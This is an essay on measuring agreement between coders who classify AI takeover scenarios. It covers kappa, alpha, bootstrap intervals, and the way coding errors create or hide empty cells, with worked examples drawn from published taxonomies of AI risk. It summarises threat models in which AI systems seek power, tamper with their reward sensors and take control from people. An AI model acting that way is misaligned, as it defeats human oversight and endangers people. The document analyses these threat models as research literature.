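With three or more coders, the researcher counts agreement by pairs. If two coders say "fast" and a third says "slow", one of the three pairs agrees. Artstein and Poesio recommend using one coefficient for all the coders instead of averaging separate kappas. Alpha can cover all the coders without any change to the method. Fleiss's kappa can too, but despite its name it extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, so the report should specify which kappa it uses.

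According to Hayes and Krippendorff, alpha does not depend on the number of coders, which seems to conflict with the finding that agreement tends to fall as a team grows. The apparent conflict arises partly because people measure agreement in different ways. Suppose each coder answers a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two coders will agree on 82% of scenarios. Three will be unanimous on only 73%, although the average pair among them will still agree on 82%. Checking each pair as well as the overall figure is useful because a mediocre alpha can come from three coders who all struggle or from two who agree and one who has misunderstood a rule.

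Some codebooks let coders choose several values for one text. One coder might list both a badly specified goal and a badly learned one as sources of misalignment, while another lists only the badly specified goal. The documentation for a Perl program on MetaCPAN describes two distances for alpha that give partial credit in such cases. The Jaccard index divides the number of values that both coders chose by the number that either chose, which gives these coders half credit. MASI, a stricter distance that Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2006, multiplies the Jaccard index by two thirds if one list contains the other, which gives them a third. For a map, a yes/no alpha for each value is usually better than either distance. Half credit is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a scenario involves a badly learned goal, because the coders disagree about that.

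The R package *krippendorffsalpha* handles missing codes and any number of coders, and lets researchers supply their own distance functions.

### How uncertain the figure is

An alpha of 0.51 from forty scenarios could easily have been 0.4 or 0.6 with forty others. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw forty scenarios at random from the original forty, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculate alpha for the new set. They repeat this several thousand times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The range of the remaining values is a 95% confidence interval.

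For the takeoff table, a standard approximation gives an interval for kappa of about 0.28 to 0.72, and a bootstrap should give a similar one. The interval is so wide that the coding could be nearly useless or good enough for many researchers to accept.

Hayes and Krippendorff bootstrapped their newspaper example and got an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. They also calculated the probability that the true alpha was below a chosen minimum, which was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. This probability is often more useful than the interval for deciding whether the coding is good enough.

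Rare values make the bootstrap unstable. In the alignment table, the coders agree on "achieved" for only one scenario. About 36% of the redrawn sets will not contain that scenario, and in those sets alpha is zero, negative or undefined. In others it appears two or three times, and alpha is much higher than 0.29. The interval runs from below zero to above 0.7, so forty scenarios with one agreed exception provide very little evidence of how well coders recognise exceptions.

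Bootstrap methods differ in what they resample. Hayes and Krippendorff's program resamples pairs of codes, while *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) resampled whole items, each with all three raters' codes. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) cautions that its interval is only a rough guide because its bootstrap differs from the one Krippendorff proposed. Resampling whole scenarios is easy to explain and keeps each scenario's codes together. If the coders classified endings, the researcher should resample whole texts, since endings from the same text are not independent.

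The interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of coders. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports agreement among ten physicians with intervals based on resampling the questions, and notes that these intervals apply only to that panel. Similarly, an interval of 0.75 to 0.90 for two scenario coders suggests that those two people would agree similarly on similar texts. Only a test with other coders can show whether two other people would.

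### Thresholds and labels

Many researchers rely on coded data if alpha is at least 0.80, draw tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard the variable if it is lower. The convention goes back to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, where he remarked that correlations between two coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. This makes sense because random coding errors obscure any real relationship between variables. But his remark was about relationships across many texts, and whether a cell is empty can depend on one text, so the 0.8 threshold doesn't automatically apply to empty cells. Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff's later work, say that how much agreement is enough depends on the purpose of the study.

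The labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 have even less justification. They called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect, and they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. The takeoff codes are moderately reliable under their scheme, but under Krippendorff's the researcher should discard them.

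Neither scheme works if researchers apply it to whichever coefficient they like. In the alignment example, the same codes give a "fair" kappa and an "almost perfect" AC1. The cutoffs for the labels also change. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a study of how well people and programs extract information about datasets from research papers, includes a chart that attributes to Landis and Koch a scale on which agreement is "fair" from 0.4, "moderate" from 0.6 and "substantial" from 0.8. Each label starts about 0.2 higher than in the original. A reader who sees only the word "substantial" can't tell which scale the writer used, so it is always better to report the number.

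### One figure for each variable

An average across variables can pass a reliability threshold even when one variable falls far below it. If eight of the nine takeoff and alignment variables have an alpha of 0.86 and "continuity" has 0.35, the average is 0.80. A map that separates gradual from sudden takeoffs would depend on "continuity". This happened with the recruitment category in the study of AI incidents.

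Agreement is often lowest on the variable that requires the most interpretation. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, raters judged 300 questionnaire items on several scales and agreed much less on how far an item depends on living in the human world than on the other scales. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, used alpha to rank 46 language models that coded invented interviews with refugees. They concluded that overall figures were not enough to decide whether to use a model, partly because the models differed in how well they recognised needs that people expressed indirectly. AI scenarios also contain much that is only implied, such as whether anyone could still switch the machines off.

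Pooling all the variables' codes to calculate a single alpha is worse than averaging the variables' separate alphas. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) notes that a pooled alpha is not an average of the separate ones and can differ widely from them. Suppose two coders answer two yes/no questions about forty scenarios. Each answers yes 36 times to "does AI outperform human experts?" and four times to "is there a global treaty on AI?" On each question, the coders' four exceptions don't overlap, so they agree on 32 scenarios and alpha is −0.10. If the researcher pools all the answers, alpha is 0.60. The pooled alpha is higher because both coders usually answer yes to the first question and no to the second, even though they never agree on which scenarios have a treaty.

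Krippendorff therefore calculates alpha one variable at a time. A researcher interested in a particular cell can also treat it as a separate yes/no variable, recording whether each coder placed each scenario in it. If coders rarely use the cell, its alpha will be unstable for the reasons above, so the report should also list the scenarios that either coder placed there.

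## What published classifications of the same AI scenarios show

Between 2021 and 2023, three groups classified overlapping collections of AI takeover stories and published their codes. None set out to test reliability or reported a kappa or an alpha. But they explained many of their choices, and two writers whose work they had coded replied publicly, so we can see where the codes differ and often why.

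### One empty cell out of eight

In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven takeover scenarios on three main variables: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner.

In the "brain-in-a-box" scenario, one system suddenly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In Andrew Critch's "Flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months. His "Production Web" is a slower version in which automated companies maximise output until they use up things people need, such as drinking water. In the first of Christiano's three scenarios, AI systems optimise measurable stand-ins for what people want, and people gradually lose control. In the second, the systems come to seek influence, and they behave well until a crisis gives them an opportunity. In the third, "Another (outer) alignment failure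 story", systems trained to make the world look good eventually seize the sensors. In Kokotajlo's story, takeoff is gradual and one AI pulls ahead of its rivals.

*Clarke and Martin's codes, arranged as a grid*

| | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump, one system | Brain-in-a-box | Brain-in-a-box |
| Sudden jump, many systems | Flash economy | – |
| No jump, one system | Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo |
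| No jump, many systems | Christiano's first, Another failure story, Production Web | Christiano's second |

The only empty cell is the one for a sudden jump with many systems and inner misalignment. Two other cells contain only Kokotajlo's story, which Clarke and Martin think could involve either inner or outer misalignment. If the classification had a separate value for stories that leave the type of misalignment open, those two cells would be empty too.

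Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI has no separate entry in the grid. Clarke and Martin described it as an elaboration of Christiano's second scenario, which implies a gradual takeoff, many systems and inner misalignment. A reader objected that the analysis applied to all the scenarios, though perhaps less clearly to those with many systems. One of the classifiers agreed, except for the brain-in-a-box stories, and quoted a passage in which Carlsmith declines to assume several conditions that people often associate with AI catastrophe. The reader replied that declining to assume something is different from assuming its opposite. Carlsmith then confirmed that he meant the report to cover fast and slow takeoff, one system and many, and inner and outer misalignment, provided that the systems end up seeking power and this leads to catastrophe.

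Carlsmith's report leaves all three of the codebook's variables open, so its published argument also applies to the empty cell, in which several systems suddenly become superintelligent with goals nobody gave them. However, the report doesn't provide a story about that case.

### DeepMind's two question marks

In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind classified ten texts by two variables. The first is the technical cause of the problem. In *specification gaming*, developers give bad feedback on the training data. The team counts feedback as good only if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. In *goal misgeneralization*, the system competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. The second variable is the path to catastrophe, which is either power-seeking by AI systems or interactions between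 systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

*DeepMind's classification, with texts identified by author*

| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Cohen | Carlsmith, Christiano's second, Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Hubinger, Soares |
| Interaction of multiple systems | Christiano's first, Critch | ? | ? |

DeepMind's team added the two question marks itself to show what it calls potential gaps in the literature, and it would like to see stories that fill them. The team says it hasn't analysed the multiple-systems path very much and concentrated on the most popular writings about technical sources of risk. Ten well-known texts are a small sample, so the gaps may not exist in the wider literature.

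Clarke and Martin coded Christiano's second scenario as having many systems and inner misalignment, but having many systems is not enough to place it in one of the gaps. The DeepMind team expects every realistic story to have several AI systems, and reserves the bottom row for stories in which interactions between systems cause the catastrophe.

The plot of this scenario sounds a lot like the bottom row, and it is a better reason to put the scenario there than Clarke and Martin's code is. *Threat Model Literature Review* describes people who are extremely reliant on AI, one system that does something catastrophic, and a cascade of failures in other systems. But the systems also seek influence deliberately, which is why DeepMind put the scenario in the top row. Clarke and Martin also note that a similar takeover could happen without the crisis if the systems were capable enough, so the cascade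 may not be essential. I would leave the scenario where DeepMind put it. A codebook that let coders record both paths would put it in both rows and remove one question mark, either the middle one under DeepMind's code for the cause or the right-hand one under Clarke and Martin's.

A stronger candidate comes from outside DeepMind's ten texts. In a follow-up to their classification, Martin and Clarke invented four scenarios by varying their assumptions. In one, "Failed Production Web", AI systems built for different market niches try to work together but keep defrauding each other. Eventually they attack each other physically, and the war kills people as a side effect. The cause is either a flaw in how the systems model one another or inner misalignment. If it is inner misalignment, the scenario seems to belong in the bottom row, under "both causes" if the developers also rewarded crude production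 targets, or otherwise under goal misgeneralization. The sketch is only a paragraph long, and a coder could argue that systems which defraud each other are seeking power. Still, it appeared the year before DeepMind's table, so at least one gap in the table may reflect which texts DeepMind collected rather than what had been written.

The DeepMind team notes that the five stories in the middle column would still hold if one of the two causes were absent. Under the codebook above, that is closer to "open" than to "both". A researcher looking for stories that require both bad feedback and misgeneralization might find none in either row of that column.

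### Two disputed codes

Michael Cohen and colleagues imagine an advanced agent that learns from a reward. Suppose it is rewarded for keeping a room at a certain temperature, as measured by a thermometer. From its past rewards, the agent could conclude that people are rewarding it for the room's temperature or for the number on the thermometer. It can test this, for instance by warming the thermometer while the room stays cold. If the reward follows the thermometer, the agent will take control of the thermometer and, they argue, probably cause a catastrophe by making sure nobody can take it back.

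DeepMind coded this as specification gaming. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* (2023), which an intern at EffiSciences compiled partly to correct DeepMind's codes, treats it as closer to goal misgeneralization. Cohen had already made a similar point in a comment on DeepMind's review, writing that the discussion of the two explanations "is fundamentally about goal (mis)generalization."

There is a good argument for each code. Before the experiment, every reward fitted both explanations, and a well-motivated agent would have earned the same rewards by heating the room. On that view, the feedback was good and the agent generalized wrongly from it. But when the agent warms the thermometer and receives a reward, the feedback is bad, and under DeepMind's definition a single bad data point is enough for specification gaming. The correct code therefore depends on whether the experiment counts as part of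 training, and DeepMind's definition needs a rule about when training ends. If the agent never stops learning, the experiment probably does count, which favours specification gaming. If training ended before the experiment, goal misgeneralization fits better.

The people in this dispute also use the term "goal misgeneralization" differently. A member of the DeepMind team asked Cohen whether it would make the agent ignore the reward and pursue some other goal. Cohen agreed that an agent convinced that its goal was the room's temperature would leave the thermometer alone, but he wouldn't call this misgeneralization, because it is a perfectly valid reading of the past rewards.

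The dispute over Christiano's first scenario is about the other variable, whether the AI systems seek power. *Threat Model Literature Review* describes the original text as somewhat ambiguous on this point and mentions later comments suggesting that Christiano imagined they did. The DeepMind team nevertheless analysed a version without power-seeking, explaining that this version differs most from the other stories and that many people think of the scenario that way.

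Clarke and Martin, by contrast, wrote that all seven of their scenarios, explicitly including this one, involve highly agentic systems, meaning systems that pursue large-scale goals by making and carrying out plans. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* uses the same scenario as its example of a disaster that could happen even if no AI were agentic.

DeepMind's choice is reasonable for a team deciding which dangers to study, because it keeps a distinct possibility under consideration. It is a poor way to classify what has been written. If coders give each ambiguous text whichever reading makes it most distinctive, the texts will spread out over the grid, and the literature will look more varied than it is.

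*How the two disputed codes change the specification-gaming column*

| | Power-seeking | Interaction of multiple systems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's codes | Cohen | Christiano's first, Critch |
| Cohen moved to goal misgeneralization | Empty | Christiano's first, Critch |
| Christiano's first coded with power-seeking | Cohen, Christiano's first | Critch |
| Both changes | Christiano's first | Critch |

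Cohen's paper is the only text in its cell, so recoding it alone creates a third gap. Recoding Christiano's first scenario as well fills that gap. Other texts are also hard to place. DeepMind put Soares's text under goal misgeneralization but called the code a bit ambiguous because his argument might also involve specification gaming. A later commenter who endorses the scheme wanted to add a second text by Soares. The commenter would probably put it in Cohen's cell but thought it could also be goal misgeneralization.

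### The same coders, the same stories

In their follow-up, Martin and Clarke coded the seven stories on four more variables, including the strength of the competitive pressure to deploy AI and "hackability" (how far short-term fixes can keep AI systems behaving well). Some of the new codes conflict with their earlier ones, or with each other.

In the first post, Clarke and Martin inferred that "Another (outer) alignment failure story" probably needs somewhat stronger competitive pressure than Christiano's first scenario, or else faster progress, because it has more accidents and something must explain why people keep deploying the systems. In the follow-up, they inferred that it assumes weaker pressure, because people in the story put so much coordinated effort into repairs. Each inference is sensible by itself, but they conflict because the coders worked out how strong the pressure would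 have to be for different parts of the plot to make sense. The rule proposed earlier, which allows an inference only when the text leaves one value possible, would have given "not stated".

One post gives conflicting hackability ratings for "Production Web". In the table, its rating is similar to that of Christiano's first scenario, but in the discussion it is similar to that of "Another (outer) alignment failure story", which has a lower rating in the table. A researcher recording the rating would get a different value depending on which passage they used.

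A scenario can be hard to code even when its authors built it from chosen values. For "Compounding Disasters", Martin and Clarke assumed very strong competitive pressure, very incompetent decisions and very low hackability. In the scenario, AI advisers mislead governments, autonomous weapons attack cities, and AI systems take over a world already weakened by earlier disasters. But the description ends by saying that alignment may be easily hackable in this situation, though the damage stops anyone from trying. Coders could therefore disagree about hackability, depending on whether they take its value from the first sentence or the last.

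### When a variant counts as a new scenario

Besides "Compounding Disasters", "Failed Production Web" and "Automated War", Martin and Clarke described a takeover by a narrow AI with one decisive skill, such as an exceptional ability to manipulate people. They adapted Kokotajlo's story by lowering the level of ability that a takeover requires. Whether the result is a new scenario or a version of Kokotajlo's depends on the variables used to classify them. Both stories would fall in the same cell of the eight-cell grid, but a variable for how general the AI's abilities are would separate them.

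Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had the same difficulty when they surveyed AI safety and governance researchers. They asked how likely various scenarios were, given that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, respondents gave a combined 49% to three takeover scenarios (a version of brain-in-a-box and Christiano's two), 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to "Other".

The 25% may overstate the share of catastrophes that the list leaves out, because at least a few respondents explicitly described their "Other" scenario as a variation on one of the three takeover stories. These respondents had in effect coded their own scenarios, using narrower categories than the researchers did. One of the two classifiers concluded that the stories in their post covered between 50% and 75% of the probability, and probably closer to 50%. The number of variants isn't available, so readers can't correct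 the 25% from the published summary. A second person could have corrected it by applying a rule for what counts as a variant to the free-text answers.

### Why no sound coefficient follows

One obstacle to calculating kappa from the published codes is that their variables don't match. Outer misalignment resembles specification gaming, and inner misalignment resembles goal misgeneralization, but some scenarios fit one category without fitting its counterpart. Suppose developers train a factory AI to maximise output, and in every training example more output is what a well-motivated AI would have aimed for. After deployment, the AI drains a town's reservoir to keep production up. Clarke and Martin would call this outer misalignment, because the AI faithfully pursues a badly chosen objective. Under DeepMind's definition, the training feedback was good, so the failure is goal misgeneralization.

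The collections also barely overlap. DeepMind and Clarke and Martin both coded only three of the same scenarios, Christiano's two and Critch's "Production Web", or four if Carlsmith's report counts. If "outer" means specification gaming and "inner" means goal misgeneralization, they agree on two of the three, which gives a kappa of 0.40. They differ on Christiano's second scenario, which Clarke and Martin code as "inner" and DeepMind codes as "both causes". But Clarke and Martin add in a footnote that it isn't crucial to this scenario whether the training objective was a good one, and DeepMind says that its "both causes" stories would still work without one of the causes. Someone could reasonably treat the two codes as equivalent, which would raise kappa to 1. Kappa is not worth reporting when it depends this much on how one term is translated.

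*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* covers more of the same texts as DeepMind's review, but its compiler had access to DeepMind's codes, recommended the review to readers and invited anyone to suggest edits. Where the two agree, the compiler may have accepted DeepMind's judgement. A disagreement such as the one over Cohen is more informative, because the compiler saw the existing code and rejected it. The compiler also lists Carlsmith's report as a discrepancy and asks whether DeepMind considers it to be about outer misalignment. DeepMind's table lists the report under both causes, so the compiler may have misread the table rather than disagreed about the report. The compiler states that, as far as they know, the original authors haven't agreed to the codes.

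DeepMind's table and the cheat sheet also use question marks differently. In DeepMind's table, a question mark means that no text in the collection fits the cell. In the cheat sheet, it means either that an author gives no information, which would be coded "not stated", or that the compiler hasn't found any yet.

### A newer classification and some measured figures

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies six broad types of risk, such as cyberattacks and gradual loss of control, on seven dimensions. The "polarity" dimension distinguishes risks posed by a single AI agent from risks that arise when several interact and nobody can trace the harm to one of them. This is closer to DeepMind's "interaction" than to Clarke and Martin's count of systems. Chin's codes can't be compared directly with theirs because a type of risk can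 include many different stories.

Chin is the sole author, and some of the codes merit a second opinion. Chin codes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as "internalized", which by Chin's definition means that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved in the activity. But the consequence listed for the same risk is mass injury and death, and a coder who thinks of the victims as bystanders would choose "externalized".

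Measured agreement has to come from other kinds of text. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, a study of 150 AI incidents, reports a low alpha for AI recruitment, where the coders disagreed over dismissals. The figure is 0.43 in the text and 0.44 in the table, which allows a rough reconstruction. Suppose the first author put ten incidents under recruitment, the published total, and the second coder put only three of those ten there and no others. They would agree on 143 of the 150 incidents, or 95%, and alpha would be 0.439, which truncates to 0.43 and rounds to 0.44. The fit isn't perfect, because if the second coder had put all seven disputed incidents under supervision, alpha for that category would be 0.77, not the reported 0.79. But if the reconstruction is roughly right, the two coders agreed on only three of the ten recruitment incidents.

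The study's mean alpha of 0.94 does not show how well people would agree when classifying AI futures narratives. Twelve of the 21 categories have an alpha of exactly 1, and three of those (AI education, AI games and smart homes) contain only two incidents each. The team also met regularly to refine the coding, which may have raised the final figures. Incidents are also easier to classify than scenarios because they have already happened and usually involve a named product. It is much easier to decide whether a robot injured a factory worker than whether the systems in Christiano's first scenario seek power.

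*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classified 1,612 risks from 65 documents, which is material closer to scenarios. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. The agreement figures in the paper's methods are for the selection of documents. Two people agreed on 21 of 23 records in a trial, and on all of the full texts that they both screened, which were 10% of the total. Like the kappa that Barnett and colleagues report, these figures don't cover the coding of the contents.

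Slattery and colleagues use the codes to identify neglected subjects. They list competitive dynamics, such as companies or states racing to deploy AI, as relatively underexplored because they account for only 1% of the risks. In *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, competitive pressure is the most frequently cited factor behind misalignment. The two collections differ in both content and coding rules. Slattery and colleagues assign each risk to the single most relevant category, so a race that leads to an unsafe product may count only as an unsafe product. The cheat sheet's compiler used "competitive pressure" for all sorts of harmful social dynamics. Even within the repository, the subject looks much less neglected when counted by document, since 21% of the documents mention it.

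## How coding errors create and hide empty cells

Nobody measured the error rates of the coders behind those published classifications, so readers can't calculate the probability that a gap such as DeepMind's two question marks is a coding mistake. The calculation takes a few lines for an invented map with known error rates.

### One scenario in one cell

Suppose a map has three variables with two values each. Takeoff is fast or slow, alignment succeeds or fails, and there is one dominant AI system or many. Both values of each variable are equally common. Every scenario has a correct value on each variable, and each of the two coders chooses it with probability *a*, the coder's accuracy. Errors are independent across variables and between coders.

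Two coders agree on a variable if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Chance agreement is 0.5 because the values are equally common, so kappa simplifies to (2*a* − 1)². A coder places a scenario in its true cell only by being right on all three variables, which has probability *a*³.

*Calculated from the model: what an empty cell is worth*

| Accuracy on each variable | Kappa | Chance that a cell's only scenario ends up elsewhere | Support for "none" over "exactly one" if the cell looks empty |
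|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 49% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 27% | 3.7 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 14% | 7.0 to 1 |

The last column shows how many times as likely a cell is to look empty if no scenario belongs in it as if exactly one does. If none belongs there, the cell will always look empty, leaving aside for now any scenarios that coders put there by mistake. If one belongs there and accuracy is 0.90, the cell will look empty 27.1% of the time, so the ratio is 1/0.271, or 3.7.

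That is weaker evidence than the kappa makes it seem. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.64 is "substantial" agreement, yet a coder this accurate loses more than a quarter of single scenarios. Even at a kappa of 0.80, which many researchers consider high enough to rely on coded data, the chance of losing the scenario is 15%. To reduce that chance to 5%, coders would need about 98% accuracy and a kappa of 0.93.

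How confident a researcher should be that the gap is real also depends on what they expected before coding. If they thought the cell was equally likely to contain no scenarios or exactly one, they should now put the chance that it contains none at 79%. But if each of forty scenarios was equally likely to fall in any of the eight cells, a cell would seldom be empty, and one that looked empty at an accuracy of 0.90 would actually be empty only about 21% of the time. Real collections have more empty cells than this because authors' ideas cluster, but nobody knows how many more.

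Coders are much less likely to miss a cell with several scenarios.

*Calculated from the model: chance that coders miss every scenario in a cell*

| Scenarios that belong in the cell | Accuracy 0.80 | Accuracy 0.90 | Accuracy 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 49% | 27% | 14% |
| Two | 24% | 7% | 2% |
| Three | 12% | 2% | 0.3% |

At an accuracy of 0.90, a cell is about fifty times as likely to appear empty if it truly contains no scenarios as if it contains three. The coding can therefore support the claim that few authors have written such a scenario much more easily than the claim that none has.

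Extra variables have the opposite effect. A coder who is 90% accurate on each variable misplaces a cell's only scenario 19% of the time with two variables, 34% with four, and 61% with nine. Mapping all nine takeoff and alignment questions at once would therefore put most scenarios in the wrong cell, even with fairly careful coders.

### How a real gap disappears

Coders also put scenarios in cells where they don't belong. Suppose nobody has written a scenario with a fast takeoff, successful alignment and many AI systems, but the collection includes ten scenarios that each differ from that cell on one variable. A coder who gets that variable wrong and the other two right will put the scenario in the empty cell. If coders are 90% accurate on each variable, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for each scenario.

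The probability that all ten stay out is 0.919¹⁰, or 43%, so a truly empty cell will look occupied more often than not. It will look empty 25% of the time at an accuracy of 0.80 and 63% of the time at 0.95.

Those figures cover only the ten nearest scenarios. If there are 42 scenarios, six in each of the other seven cells, the eighth cell is truly empty, but it looks empty only 5% of the time at an accuracy of 0.80, 18% at 0.90 and 42% at 0.95. A researcher with inaccurate coders may well find something in every cell and conclude that authors have covered the subject thoroughly. When agreement is low, a map may therefore show too few gaps rather than too many.

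False entries make a count of one almost useless as evidence that a scenario belongs in the cell. With the same ten neighbours and an accuracy of 0.90, coders will find exactly one scenario in the cell 42% of the time if one belongs there and 38% of the time if none does, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 to 1. The researcher can easily check the entry by rereading that one text.

Checking an empty cell takes longer because the missing scenario could be in any other cell. But a coder is much more likely to miscode one variable than two or three. At an accuracy of 0.90, about 90% of the scenarios wrongly left out of a cell end up in the three cells that differ from it on one variable, so the researcher should reread the scenarios in those cells first.

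In the invented two-variable grid of thirty scenarios at the beginning, the cell for fast takeoff with alignment achieved is surprisingly empty, since a single coding error could put any of 23 scenarios there. If coders were 90% accurate on each variable and erred equally in both directions, about two scenarios would land there by mistake, and the cell would look empty only 11% of the time. The coders may be much more accurate than that, or they may rarely combine "fast" with "achieved", in which case they would also miss a scenario that belonged there.

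### What a second or third coder adds

With two coders, the researcher has to decide when to count a cell as occupied. The most cautious rule before announcing a gap is to count it as occupied if either coder puts a scenario there. A cell with only one scenario then looks empty only if both coders misplace that scenario, which has a probability of 0.271², or about 7%.

*Calculated from the model: four rules at an accuracy of 0.90, with ten scenarios one variable away*

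| Rule for putting a scenario in the cell | Misses the cell's only scenario | Leaves a truly empty cell empty |
|---|---|---|
| One coder decides | 27% | 43% |
| Either of two coders is enough | 7% | 18% |
| Both coders must agree | 47% | 94% |
| Majority of three coders on each variable | 8% | 76% |

Requiring both coders to agree misses the scenario almost half the time, though it sounds more rigorous. It suits a researcher who wants to show that a cell is occupied. If the claim is that a cell is empty, even one coder placing a scenario there is a reason to look again, and requiring a second coder to agree would discard that evidence.

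Three coders do better than one in both columns if the researcher takes the majority code on each variable before working out the cell. Each majority code is then right 97.2% of the time. Taking a majority only on whether the whole cell matches would miss more scenarios. If three coders each made one mistake, on different variables, all three would leave the scenario out, even though two of the three were right on any given variable.

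All these gains depend on the coders making different mistakes. This matters much more for the map than whether one coder's mistakes on different variables are related. The model assumes they are independent, which is rather artificial, since a coder who skips an epilogue may get both alignment and the number of systems wrong. But with 90% accuracy on each of the three variables, a coder puts the scenario in the wrong cell between 10% and 30% of the time, however the errors are related, and the model's 27% is near the top of that range.

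### When both coders make the same mistake

Unequal frequencies are the easiest departure from the model to deal with. They change how kappa relates to accuracy. As calculated earlier, two coders who are each 95% accurate get a kappa of 0.45 if alignment succeeds in only 5% of scenarios. A researcher who put 0.45 into the model would conclude that the coders were 84% accurate and would expect far too many mistakes.

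The opposite problem, a high kappa for codes that are often wrong, is more dangerous. It arises when some texts are harder than others. Suppose coders always get 80% of scenarios right and can only guess on the remaining 20%. Their average accuracy is still 90%, but their kappa on each variable rises from 0.64 to 0.80 because their mistakes fall on the same scenarios. One coder loses a cell's only scenario 17.5% of the time, and both lose it 15.3% of the time. Adding a second coder therefore cuts the risk by only an eighth, compared with almost three quarters in the original model.

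Coders sometimes all give the same wrong answer, as they do with the 2036 story. If this happens with one text in ten and they all classify the rest correctly, accuracy is 90% but kappa is still 1. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* reports a case from a project that labelled names in text, where annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-identify names.

The model can include shared mistakes through a correlation *r* between the two coders' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the coders always err on the same scenarios. Kappa is then (2*a* − 1)² + 4*ra*(1 − *a*). Because both *a* and *r* are unknown, many combinations of accuracy and correlation give the same kappa.

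*Calculated from the model: two pairs of coders with equal kappa*

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each coder | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between their errors | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One coder misses the cell's only scenario | 27% | 49% |
| Both coders miss it | 7% | 33% |

A larger sample would make the estimate of the pairs' shared kappa of 0.64 more precise, but it wouldn't show researchers which pair they had. To find that out, they would need some scenarios with known correct values.

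Experiments with AI judges can compare the judges' answers with labels that people had already given the items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the roughly two independent judges mentioned earlier, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) is about 2.2. By the same formula, two coders with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent coders.

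Unanimous coders can still share the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors, so researchers can't assume that coders from three companies will make different mistakes.

The causes of shared errors are harder to identify. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that 32 judges all disagreed with the human labels on 38, 8 and 4 items in three test sets. It notes that such clusters can arise because some items are harder than others, even if the models have no flaw in common. A few of the human labels may also be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that automated judges agreed with each other more than with human raters. It lists possible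 reasons, including reading instructions too literally, not knowing the raters' unstated conventions, and reluctance to award the highest level, but its data can't distinguish between them.

Human scenario coders could share all of those habits. New coders will probably repeat a mistake caused by a hard text, but an outsider may notice one caused by a convention that the original coders picked up in training. In either case, a scenario that everyone misplaces is missing from the cell where it belongs.

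Shared bias means that coders' mistakes mostly go in the same direction. Suppose two coders always recognise a failure of alignment but recognise a success only 80% of the time, perhaps because they want more proof of success than the codebook requires. If the two outcomes are equally common, each coder is still 90% accurate on alignment, and their kappa is 0.67, slightly higher than before.

If the coders are 90% accurate on the other two variables, each will wrongly move the only scenario out of an aligned cell 35% of the time, but will never add one by mistaking failure for success. Their bias therefore creates false gaps among the hopeful scenarios without hiding any real ones there, which is the pattern a researcher looking for neglected hopeful stories expects to find.

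### Rules that forbid a cell

A codebook can also keep a cell empty without any coder making a mistake. Suppose it defines a fast takeoff as one in which AI goes from human level to far above it in under a month, and tells coders to record successful alignment only if people tested the system for at least a year during that interval. Coders could apply the alignment rule with a kappa of 1, but they could not record a fast takeoff with successful alignment, because a takeoff of under a month leaves no time for a year of testing.

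Such rules are easy to miss when the two halves are on different pages. The link may also be weaker. For example, the proposal to measure takeoff by how much alignment work people can do before superintelligence would make the cell rare but not impossible.

Before coding starts, the researcher can write a short story for every cell, following the definitions as literally as possible. If no story fits a cell, either the combination is contradictory in itself or the rules make it contradictory. In this example the rules are clearly at fault, since "the takeoff lasted three weeks, and the system did what people intended throughout" makes sense. No calculation from the codes can reveal this problem, because every code is correct according to the codebook.

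### Counting what nobody saw

Ecologists have a similar difficulty. A volunteer who hears no toads at a pond can't conclude that there are none, because toads are sometimes quiet. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, used repeated visits to estimate how many ponds had toads that the volunteers missed. At 29 wetland sites in Maryland, volunteers heard American toads at 10, or 34%. They estimated that toads were present at 49%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

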